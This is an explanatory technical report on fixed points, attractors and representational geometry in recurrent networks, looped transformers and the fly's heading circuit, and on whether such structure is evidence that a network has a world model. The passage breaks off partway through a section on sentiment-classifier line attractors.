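# Fixed points and attractors as evidence of world models and understanding in neural networks

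## What are fixed points and attractors in a neural network, and what is a world model?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after applying a nonlinear function to it. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody specifies how the network should produce those outputs, so even when it performs well, the people who built it may not know how it works.

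Researchers have looked inside neural networks in two ways. Some treat the network as a dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes step by step according to a fixed rule, such as a pendulum, and search for states where the change stops. Others search the network's internal numbers for traces of whatever lies behind the data, such as the game board behind a list of moves or the map behind a list of city names. They may find that the network's internal state keeps settling in the same orderly places, or that it lies in an orderly shape. Whether either finding shows that the network has built a model of the world, or even understands it, depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

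A network's *state* is the list of numbers its units hold at a given moment, one per unit. You can picture the state of a thousand-unit network as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. The *update map*, usually written F, turns one state into the next, so applying it repeatedly moves the point along a path through the space. A *fixed point* is a state z\* that F leaves unchanged, so that F(z\*) = z\*.

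### One unit, worked through

Take the smallest network there is, a single unit that feeds back into itself:

z′ = tanh(wz)

Here z is the present state, z′ is the next state, and w is the weight of the feedback. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, leaving small numbers nearly unchanged and pushing large ones close to −1 or 1. Zero is a fixed point for any weight, because tanh(0) = 0, but what happens to a state that starts near zero depends on w. The table shows the unit starting at 0.1 with three different weights.

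| Step | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.197 | −0.197 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.636 | −0.636 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.936 | −0.936 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.957 | −0.957 |

With w = 0.5, the state roughly halves at every step and approaches 0. Every other starting value also leads to 0. Zero is therefore an *attractor*, a state towards which nearby states move, and its *basin of attraction* (all the starting states that lead to it) is the whole number line. The update map is also a *contraction*, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, here two. A contraction always has exactly one fixed point, and every path leads to it.

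With w = 2, the state moves away from zero and settles near 0.96. If it had started at −0.1, it would have settled near −0.96. The unit now has two attractors. Zero is still a fixed point, but it is unstable because any small change moves the state toward one of the attractors. All positive starting values form the basin of +0.96, and all negative ones form the basin of −0.96.

The slope of the update map explains the difference. One update multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by the slope at that point. For this unit, the slope at any fixed point z is w(1 − z²). At zero it equals w, so small deviations halve when w = 0.5 and double when w = 2. At ±0.96 with w = 2 it is about 0.17, so each update removes more than four fifths of a small deviation. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) proves that units of this type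 have a single stable state at 0 for weights up to 1, and two stable states whose basins meet at 0 for weights above 1.

A unit with two attractors can store information about a past input. Suppose the state is at −0.96 and we add a constant input of 1 inside the tanh for three steps. The state moves to −0.72, then −0.42, then +0.16. Because it is now above zero, it rises to +0.96 after the input stops and stays there, which records that the input occurred. Vecoven and colleagues built networks from adjustable units like this and tested whether they could read 600 random numbers and then output the first one. Their better design reached a mean squared error of 0.0005. Two standard recurrent designs of the same size had an error of about 1, the same as a network that always outputs zero.

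An input can also create or destroy fixed points for as long as it lasts. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves this for a single tanh unit with recurrent weight w and a constant input. If w is between 0 and 1, there is exactly one fixed point. For larger weights there are one, two or three, depending on the input. For w = 2, the number changes at inputs of about ±0.53. So a network's fixed points are only defined for a particular input.

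The last column of the table has a weight of −2. The sizes match those for w = 2, but the sign flips at every step, so the state settles into alternating between +0.96 and −0.96. Neither value is a fixed point, but together they form an attracting *cycle*, which draws in nearby states. The switch from a fixed point to a cycle happens when the slope at the fixed point drops below −1, and *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) describes the same transition in the average activity of a whole network.

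### Many units at once

With a thousand units, the *Jacobian* replaces the single slope as the description of what happens near a fixed point. It is a square table of how much a small change in each unit now will change each unit at the next step. Along certain directions, the Jacobian simply multiplies a small displacement by a number, called an *eigenvalue*. (Eigenvalues may be complex numbers, in which case the displacement also rotates.) *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual test, which is that a fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is smaller than one in absolute value.

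A fixed point that is stable in most directions and unstable in a few is called a *saddle*. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a network of 1,000 units to act as three independent memory switches. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrived at random on three input lines, and each of three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own line. They found 26 fixed points in the trained network. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The remaining sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and these sat on the borders between memories. When Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the network's state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed into the neighbouring memory. They had trained the network only to produce the right outputs, and had not designed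 the attractors or the saddles between them.

When an eigenvalue is very close to one, a displacement in the corresponding direction barely grows or shrinks, so the network retains it. The simplest example is a unit without the tanh and with a weight of exactly 1, which follows the rule z′ = z + x. Every value of z is a fixed point when there is no input, and z keeps a running total of any inputs that arrive. Trained networks can contain an approximate version of this called a *line attractor*, a line of nearly stable fixed points. The state moves towards the line from the sides and can stay anywhere along it. How long the total lasts depends on the eigenvalue λ. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses the time constant 1/|log|λ||, the number of steps in which a displacement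 falls to about 37 per cent of its size. This is between one and two steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 steps for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

Larger networks have cycles too. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, the network's state followed a loop around a fixed point with two unstable directions. The rotation speed they calculated from the eigenvalues at that point closely matched the frequency of the wave.

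### What gets repeated

All of this presupposes some map that gets applied again and again, and in neural networks at least three different processes fit that description.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its state h after each one according to h′ = F(h, x), where x is the latest word or measurement. Because x keeps changing, researchers must hold it constant to look for fixed points, and they usually set it to zero. The fixed points they find then show where the network's state would drift if the input stayed at zero.

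A *looped model* is a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) that sends its state through the same block of layers several times before it gives an output. Time here means passes through the block, while the text stays the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four such models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each state was from the one reached after 128 passes. Three of the models settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own resting state, so the state went through the same sequence on every pass. This appears as a cycle if the state is recorded after each layer, and as a fixed point if it is recorded once per pass.

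In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count approximately stationary states as fixed points. In one measurement on the looped model Huginn, they treated a token (a word or piece of a word) as settled once its state changed by less than 2 per cent per pass and stayed below that threshold. Different tokens settled after different numbers of passes, and later tokens often settled before earlier ones.

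The remaining process is re-encoding. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from the list. Fumero and colleagues decode a state and encode the result, repeatedly applying z′ = E(D(z)). In ordinary use, an autoencoder encodes and decodes an image only once. The analyst adds the loop, whereas recurrent and looped models run theirs as part of their normal operation. An attractor of the re-encoding map may well reveal something about the weights, as Fumero and colleagues maintain, but it cannot guide the autoencoder's normal operation, because the state never moves to the attractor in ordinary use.

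### How researchers find fixed points

One can find an attractor by letting the network run until it stops. Running the dynamics backwards, where that is possible, leads to points that are unstable in every direction. Neither method finds a saddle. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation problem. They defined a quantity q, half the squared speed of the state. For a network that moves in steps this is

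q(z) = ½ ‖z − F(z)‖²,

half the squared distance between a state and its update. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. A standard optimisation routine starts from some state and moves downhill in q until it can get no lower.

The unit with w = 2 shows the advantage of the downhill search. When the unit runs from 0.1, its value climbs to 0.96. The search from 0.1 instead moves down to 0, the unstable fixed point, because q falls in that direction. From any start above about 0.44, the search finds 0.96. The search follows the slope of q rather than the network's own updates, so it can reach points that the network would move away from.

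The results depend on where the search begins, and researchers usually start from states that the network visits while doing its task. Sussillo and Barak used 600 of these states for the memory network. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports a search from 10,000. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a search with only six starting states for each of two modes of activity.

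A search may also stop at a point where q is low but not zero. With a constant input of 0.55, the w = 2 unit loses its two negative fixed points. Yet near z = −0.72 each update still moves the state by less than 0.01, and a state coming from −0.96 takes about twenty steps to pass. Sussillo and Barak call such points slow points and analyse them alongside the true fixed points, because a task may end before the state has moved on. The cut-off for q is a choice. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted any point with a mean squared difference below 10⁻⁸ and got similar results with other cut-offs. The rhythm-switching study used 10⁻¹⁰ on the plain squared difference. Either cut-off would reject the slow point described above.

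A search of this kind may miss some fixed points, so the number it reports is best read as a minimum. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) compares an approximate algorithm (not the minimisation of q) with an exact method on a network with 17 known fixed points. The approximate algorithm generally missed some of them when given the same computing budget as the exact method.

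### Movement and arrangement

Attractors describe how a network's state changes under repeated updates. Much of the evidence cited for world models instead concerns *representational geometry*, which is how a network's activations for different inputs are arranged relative to one another. For example, a language model's activations for the names of the months may lie in a circle. That circle is an arrangement of twelve separate measurements, and there need not be an update map that takes the activation for January to the one for February.

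The one-unit example shows that the same geometry can come from different dynamics. If the units with w = 2 and w = −2 are run from many starting values, plots of where they end up show the same two dots, at +0.96 and −0.96. With w = 2, each dot is a fixed point that can store a bit indefinitely, but with w = −2, the state leaves each dot at the next step.

Networks trained on the same task can also differ in geometry depending on their design. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the design, activation function, size, training penalty and random seed. The tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine waves, and adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. They compared geometry by finding the linear transformation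 that best aligned two networks' responses and scoring the fit. The networks fell into groups according to their design, and a trained network could resemble an untrained one of the same design more than a trained one of another design.

To compare dynamics on the memory task, they drew a graph for each network, with its fixed points as nodes. They found the links by starting the network near each fixed point 100 times and noting where its state went. The graphs were much the same across architectures. The comparison slightly overstates this agreement because it left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than a tenth of the population. Even so, the fixed points here depended on the task, while the geometry depended considerably on the architecture. This is why some methods compare dynamics directly. The method in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025)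 can distinguish systems that have similar shapes but move differently, and can match systems that move alike but have different shapes.

Evidence about one therefore does not carry over to the other. Finding a circle in a network's activations does not show that the network has an attractor, and a network can have an attractor whose position does not correspond to anything.

### What counts as a world model

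"World model" has meant a mental model in psychology, a simulator for planning in robotics and, loosely, any sign of common sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) complain of heated conversations in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about. Their paper, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposes a definition that experimenters can test and illustrates it with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

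It has four ingredients. There is a world W, in this case a real living room. An observation process α turns the world into data, as the robot's camera turns the room into images. The network computes activations Z from the data, by a function f₁, and goes on from the activations to an output, the commands to the motors. Finally there is a simplified world state M, which for the robot is its position on a floor plan. A function φ takes the full room, dust and sofa cushions included, to that position. The network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers the same position from the activations:

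φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for the states w of the world.

The direct route from the room to the floor plan and the route through the camera, the network and g lead to the same spot. In practice, g is often a linear *probe*, a function that researchers train to read a property of the world from activations. The match is approximate in practice, and Li and colleagues allow for that.

Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. If g could be any function, almost any network would contain a model of almost anything, because one could pick a function at random and declare its output to be M. If g were very complicated, it might do the modelling by itself, with the network doing little more than preserving the information. When the world is a living room, a "simple" φ may just be one that a person can readily understand. Li and colleagues admit that this is vague.

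Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the data. Suppose a ceiling camera shows the robot as a bright dot on a dark floor. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding the results gives the robot's position from left to right. This is a linear function of the image, so a linear probe that finds the position in the activations doesn't show that the network learned it. If the camera is instead on the robot, looking at table legs, position is no longer a linear function of the pixels, and a successful probe is stronger evidence of a learned model. Li and colleagues point out that even counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, and that by a theorem of Floris Takens a long enough record of one measured quantity can preserve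 the shape of a whole physical system.

It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read M from the output. If the robot's network were trained to print the robot's coordinates on a screen, finding them in the activations would be unsurprising, because the task requires them. In the original set-up, the network outputs motor commands, and the robot's position on the floor plan can't be read from these in any simple way, so the condition may well hold.

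A world model is *causal* if the network uses it. A probe can detect information in the activations that the network doesn't use, so researchers test for causality with an *intervention*. They change the activations so that the probe places the robot by the door when it is really by the sofa. The later layers depend on the modelled position if the robot then turns as it would at the door, but not if it keeps steering around the sofa. Li and colleagues require only that the model predict some aspect of the output in this way. They call a model that determines the whole output "causally complete", and expect to find one in small artificial tasks but not in a system like ChatGPT.

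A world model in the full sense meets all three conditions. This definition is still fairly modest because it covers the present state of the world and not the effects of actions, so the robot doesn't have to be able to imagine what would happen if it turned left. Good performance is not enough to qualify, because a program that looked up every position of noughts and crosses in a table would predict the game perfectly without containing a model of it. A model may also be *local*, meaning that it operates for some inputs and not others.

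The definition of a world model does not involve movement, and a network can have attractors without satisfying it. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network has eight attractors. Each represents a fact about past inputs, and the network certainly uses them. But the network does not meet the emergence condition, because it was trained to output those same three bits. The unit with w = 0.5 also has an attractor, but only because its weight is less than one.

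To say that a network with a world model also understands something is a further claim, which is disputed. Li and colleagues think the question of understanding is likely to cause misunderstandings, and would rather ask whether a network has a world model, which experiments can settle.

This report examines whether structure inside a network is evidence that the network models or understands the world. Someone iterates a network and finds that its state settles at a few points or along a line, or measures its activations and finds a circle or a map. The structure corresponds to something recognisable, such as the mood of a review or the order of the months, so the person concludes that the network models whatever produced its data, and sometimes that it understands it. Fumero and colleagues make an inference of this kind when they start image models from pure noise, follow the re-encoding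 map to its attractors, and say the result reveals semantic information stored in the weights. Such an inference is good to the extent that a network without a world model would be unlikely to show the same structure.

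## Why might an attractor be a sign of a world model?

A network that tracks something has to retain information about it between observations. If the network's activity is noisy, it also has to keep small errors from accumulating. Attractors do both, because different attractors can correspond to different conditions of the world, and activity that drifts slightly away from an attractor returns to it. So it is reasonable to expect a network that reliably tracks some part of the world to have attractors whose layout matches what it tracks.

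### A machine with two states

The expectation is easiest to check for a *finite-state machine*, a device that is in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next one according to the symbol it reads. The parity machine, for example, reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It needs two states, and a 0 leaves it in its current state while a 1 moves it to the other.

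A single tanh unit, z′ = tanh(wz), can implement this machine if the input sets its weight. With w = 2 the unit has two attractors, near −0.96 and +0.96, and with w = −2 it alternates between those same two values. In this implementation, a 0 sets the weight to 2, a 1 sets it to −2, and the values −0.96 and +0.96 stand for "even" and "odd". Starting from −0.96, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 takes the unit to +0.96, +0.96, −0.96 and +0.96, which correctly ends on "odd" after three 1s. The unit's dynamics match the machine's diagram, since repeating an input gives fixed points if that input leaves the machine's state unchanged and a two-step cycle if it swaps the two states.

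The unit still tracks parity correctly when a random error of up to 0.26 in either direction is added at every step. If z is at least 0.44, an input of 0 takes it to at least 0.70, and the error can then reduce it to no less than 0.44. The same holds on the negative side, and an input of 1 only swaps the sides. A unit without the tanh and with weights of 1 and −1 also computes parity perfectly when there is no noise, but it has no attractors, because nothing pulls a displaced state back. If its errors are spread evenly over the same range, they add up, and the state has about an even chance of drifting across zero within roughly a hundred steps, which makes the unit lose track of parity.

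Casey (1996) proved a general version of this in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. The theorem, as restated in the online textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, says that a recurrent network that robustly simulates a finite-state machine must have non-overlapping regions of its state space, one for each state of the machine. Each region has some width, and from anywhere inside it the network gives the same outputs as the machine would from the corresponding state. For the tanh unit, the two regions are the values from 0.44 upwards and the values from −0.44 downwards.

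The attractors follow from the regions. Suppose some input leaves the machine in the same state, as a 0 does in the parity machine. If that input keeps arriving, the network has to stay inside the region despite the noise, so each update must map the whole region into itself with some margin. Repeated updates then shrink the region towards a set that attracts all nearby states. In practice this set is often a single point, though it need not be. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with two recurrent units on a three-state machine and then ran it from a fine grid of starting points. One input symbol left two of the machine's states unchanged, and under that symbol the network had one attracting point in each of the two corresponding regions. The other symbol swapped two states, and under it the network settled into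 a two-step cycle between their regions. A network trained on a second machine, which had a five-state cycle, had an attracting cycle of five steps.

The theorem covers any network that already runs the machine. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed a network learning to run one. They trained a recurrent network of 100 units on every parity sequence up to length 10. At each stage of training, they recorded the network's state after each sequence, counting two sequences as one state if they led to the same activations. Early on, the result was a tree, with a separate state for every sequence. The tree fitted the training data but contained no parity machine. Around when the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, and the network became accurate on sequences up to length 10,000.

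Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging of states during training on short sequences to the output varying smoothly with the state. If one sequence leads to a state with the right output and a second leads to a nearby state with the wrong output, moving the second state towards the first reduces the error. Their analysis predicts that two states merge only if the correct outputs are the same for both after every possible continuation, and all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. It also predicts that merging needs enough data and small initial weights, so a network can fit its training set without merging such states.

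This is about as favourable as the evidence for the inference gets. The network with the tree and the network with the merged states gave the same answers on the training data, and the difference between them was visible inside. It is still a result about a tiny task, and the theorem has a demanding premise, namely that the network runs the machine robustly on inputs of any length. Tiňo and colleagues point out that researchers can extract a correct machine from a network that fails on long sequences. The regions exist for the first few steps and then degrade as the same symbol keeps arriving. (Casey also drew a corollary, that a finite network with noise in its state can perform only finite-state computations. The proof of it turned out to rely on more than the theorem states, and Casey repaired the record in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only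 Regular Languages*.)

Another question is whether a machine's states count as a world. Under Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, the parity network fails the test of emergence because parity is what it outputs. Changing the task so that the network says only whether the number of 1s is divisible by three removes this problem. Remainders of one and two both call for the answer "no", but the network must keep them apart, because one more 1 changes the answer to "yes" only if the remainder is two. Casey's theorem then requires three regions, although the network gives only two answers, and the extra region records something about the past that can't be read from the answer.

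### The fly's compass

Fruit flies have a circuit that keeps track of direction roughly as the parity unit keeps track of a bit. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) describes "compass" neurons arranged around a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Neurons that prefer similar headings excite one another, while broad inhibition quiets the rest, so a bump can sustain itself anywhere on the ring. The stable states therefore form a closed loop, in effect a line attractor with its ends joined, called a *ring attractor*. Directions also form a closed loop, so the attractor has the same shape as the set of directions it tracks.

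Other neurons move the bump around the ring when the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* proposes a mechanism based on their anatomy. These neurons appear to receive activity from the compass neurons and send it back to the ring slightly displaced, with those on the left shifting it clockwise and those on the right anticlockwise. If a turn activates one side more than the other, the bump should slide.

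Noorman and colleagues recorded from flies walking on a ball in darkness, because a ring of neurons that only relayed what the fly sees would also show a moving bump. In several flies the bump followed the turns accurately, and when the fly stood still the bump usually stayed in place, sometimes for several seconds, without drifting towards any preferred position. A fly in the dark has no landmark from which to read its heading, so the circuit has to compute it by adding up turns.

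Perturbation experiments give even stronger evidence. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues used light to switch on neurons at a different place on the ring while the fly was flying. The new bump replaced the old one, and the circuit then maintained it. According to *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Simons Foundation, 2017), the ring cannot represent north and southwest at the same time, because activity in one place suppresses activity in the other. Both findings are expected of a ring attractor. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists related signs from earlier recordings, such as the bump locking on to one of two competing stimuli and only rarely switching to the other.

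Moving the bump also changes what the fly does. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, a brief stimulus made the bump jump while the fly was walking in what seemed to be a steady direction. The fly typically turned soon afterwards in the direction that would carry the bump back, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned to where it had started. So the fly steers by the bump, if imperfectly. This is the causal test in Li and colleagues' standard. The fly's heading circuit does well on their other tests too, since you can't tell from a left turn which way the fly is facing.

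A smooth ring of stable states is also hard to get by accident in a circuit this small. In theory, a ring of few neurons would be expected to have only a few resting positions with barriers between them, so that the bump slides into the nearest one whenever the fly stops. Noorman and colleagues showed mathematically that a small ring can avoid this, but only at particular settings. In their model with six neurons, just three exact strengths of local excitation made every position equally stable, and performance was sensitive to noise and tuning errors. Structure that would rarely arise by chance is stronger evidence about its cause. But the ring is a compass because of its connections to turning and steering, and without them it would have the same stable states but would not represent anything.

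Li and colleagues also cite the rat's place cells and grid cells as world models in this sense. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many points in a room, which form a regular triangular lattice. Several research groups have reported that artificial networks trained to track their own position develop units that behave like grid cells, which suggested that tracking position requires this pattern. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, replied that the pattern depends on design choices, in particular on how the researchers encode the positions that the network has to report. Networks could learn to track position well without developing grid cells. The absence of a lattice therefore doesn't show that a network tracks position poorly, and a lattice that does appear may reflect a decision its designers made about the training target.

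### The shape of a belief

The parity machine and the fly's compass each track something definite. But data usually leave some doubt about what produced them, so a good predictor has to track probabilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) treat this as a natural intuition that needs a formal version, and derive one that an experiment could contradict.

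Their data come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token each time. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can hold a *belief state*, the list of probabilities that the process is in each hidden state. Write the belief as η. For each token x there is a table T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j while emitting x. The ideal observer's new belief after seeing x is

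η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

An invented example is a process with three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1, and then emits a letter. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8, state 2 does the same with B and state 3 with C, and each state emits each of its other two letters with probability 0.1. An observer with no information starts with the belief (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) over the three states. An A changes the belief to (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), and a second A changes it to (0.94, 0.03, 0.03). If the second letter is a B instead, the belief becomes (0.30, 0.62, 0.08). The same two letters in the opposite order give (0.62, 0.30, 0.08), because the later letter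 is stronger evidence of the current state.

Observers who start with different beliefs soon reach nearly the same belief if they see the same letters. For example, one observer might be certain that the process is in state 1 and another that it is in state 2. Both then see three As. After the first A, they give state 1 probabilities of 97 and 47 per cent respectively. After the second, the probabilities are 97 and 86 per cent, and after the third they are 97 and 95 per cent.

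Since the three probabilities add up to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. In this example, seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller triangle near the first corner, and B and C do the same near the other two. The small triangles touch only at their tips and leave a hole in the middle, so no sequence of letters ever returns the observer to complete ignorance. The next letter does the same to each small triangle, which gives nine triangles with holes between them, then 27, and so on without end. The points that remain form a *fractal*, a shape that repeats its structure at smaller and smaller scales, and this fractal is the attractor of the three update rules together. Wherever the observer starts, the belief gets ever closer to the fractal as letters arrive, and further letters move it from place to place within the fractal.

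Shai and colleagues used a three-state process of this kind, called Mess3, whose reachable beliefs also form a fractal. They trained a transformer to predict the process's next letter without giving it the hidden states or their probabilities. They then recorded the transformer's *residual stream* (the activations that each layer reads from and adds to), which had 64 numbers at each position, and used linear regression to predict from those numbers the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the three hidden states. The predicted probabilities reproduced the fractal when plotted, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

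A regression on 64 numbers can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its link to the letters, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data, the error was similar on the other 80 per cent. They also repeated the measurement during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, so it was not simply a product of the architecture or the initial weights.

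Mess3 has a weakness as evidence of a world model, though. In the invented process above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.17 plus 0.49 times the probability of state 1. The beliefs can therefore be recovered by simple arithmetic from the predictions, which the transformer was trained to produce. Mess3 is similar because the distances between its predictions match the distances between its beliefs. The fractal is then little more than the geometry of good predictions, which the emergence condition of Li and colleagues is meant to exclude.

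The second process in the experiment closes this gap. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who has just seen the first bit of a group expects 0 or 1 next with equal probability, whichever the first bit was. But the next two bits together must be 00 or 11 after a 0, and 01 or 10 after a 1, so the two beliefs differ despite giving the same next-token prediction. Many of the process's 36 distinct belief states share a next-token prediction in this way. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer kept distinctions between beliefs that it did not need for its next output. Distances between its representations followed the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

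This is the most informative number in the study, but the regression could recover the beliefs only from the concatenated activations of all the layers, not from any single layer. With so many activations and only 36 beliefs, a linear regression probably has enough freedom to arrange 36 well-separated clusters in almost any pattern. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the transformer keeps the 36 beliefs apart than that it arranges them in this exact pattern. Mess3 gives better evidence of the arrangement, because its fractal has far more points than the regression has adjustable parameters.

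The experiment also didn't show that the transformer updates beliefs. The fractal is an attractor of the ideal observer's rules, and the researchers found activations in the transformer arranged in the same shape. They say they did not test whether the transformer carries out Bayesian updates, and they did not alter the activations to see whether its predictions changed. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without the beliefs appearing in this linear form. So even perfect prediction doesn't guarantee the geometry, which training happened to produce in the experiment.

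Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied the same question in a real language model, Llama 3.2, and did intervene. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one had roughly the same average and spread as the data, and its activations lay along smooth curves as the researchers varied the average or the spread. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predictions moved quickly to the new average, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. In a plot of the predictions, the path runs from one resting place to another, and Sarfati and colleagues call both attractors.

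They then shifted the activations by hand to try to make the model predict numbers around 500. Moving in a straight line from the states for 300 towards the states for 700 shifted the average but made the spread much too large. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to its proper value. This is decent evidence that the model's output depends on the curved arrangement. But anyone can read the average and the spread directly from the model's predictions, so these beliefs have the same weakness as those for Mess3.

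### From structure back to a model

These results all derive a network's internal structure from what the network does. Casey's theorem shows that if a network runs a machine robustly, its state space has matching regions. Belief-state theory shows that if a predictor does as well as possible, its state must preserve whatever bears on the future. Inferring a world model from an attractor goes the other way, and no theorem covers that inference. A network with an attractor may not have a world model.

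Finding an attractor can still be evidence of a world model. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of finding an attractor if the network has a world model, divided by the probability of finding one if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of a world model before the discovery by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of networks with a world model have attractors, and so do 80 per cent of networks without one. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who thought a world model was 50 per cent likely should then raise that to about 54 per cent, and someone who started at 10 per cent should raise it to about 12 per cent.

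The 80 per cent figure is invented, but a high figure is plausible because attractors arise easily. A single unit with a weight of 0.5 has one, and networks can have them before any training. The 95 per cent figure matters much less, because even if every network with a world model had attractors, the probability of a world model would rise only to 56 per cent.

Failing to find an attractor can be more informative than finding one. Suppose 5 per cent of networks with a world model lack attractors, compared with 20 per cent of networks without one. If we began by thinking a world model was 50 per cent likely, finding no attractor would lower that to 20 per cent, while finding one would raise it only to about 54 per cent. Casey's theorem also gives its firmest support to conclusions drawn from missing attractors. If a network has no separate stable regions to match the states of the parity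 machine, then it is not running that machine robustly, however well it does on short sequences.

A positive finding is stronger evidence of a world model if networks without one seldom have the same structure. For illustration, the table again assumes the 95 per cent figure and even starting odds, and varies only how often networks without a world model have the structure.

| Networks without a world model that show the structure | Probability of a world model after finding it |
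|---|---|
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

The finding that a network has an attractor belongs near the top of this table. The finding that it has a stable state for each of the machine's states, and that each input moves it between them as the machine would move, belongs much lower. So does a small ring that turns with the animal and on which every heading is equally stable. The fractal's detailed shape also makes a chance match unlikely, but for Mess3 it doesn't distinguish a model of the hidden states from good next-letter predictions.

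These better rates hold only if the researcher says in advance which structure to look for. Shai and colleagues did, since the theory gave them the fractal before they examined the transformer. Suppose instead that someone inspects twelve arrangements of a network's activations, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of resembling something familiar by accident. The chance of at least one accidental match is 46 per cent, so a match found this way raises a prior probability of one half to only about two thirds.

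## What does an attractor compute in a network that classifies reviews?

The classic example of an attractor in a network trained on ordinary text comes from sentiment classification. In this task, a network reads a review one word at a time and then outputs a score, which should be positive if the reviewer was pleased and negative if not. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to do this. One was a standard ("vanilla") design. The other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the UGRNN, are *gated*, meaning that they have extra components that control how much of the old state they keep at each update. The researchers trained them on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

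### A line from bad to good

For each design, a search with the input set to zero found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a gently curved line. As a network reads a review, its state moves from a central position towards one or the other end of this line. Words such as "amazing" push it towards the positive end and words such as "horrible" towards the negative end, while neutral words barely move it.

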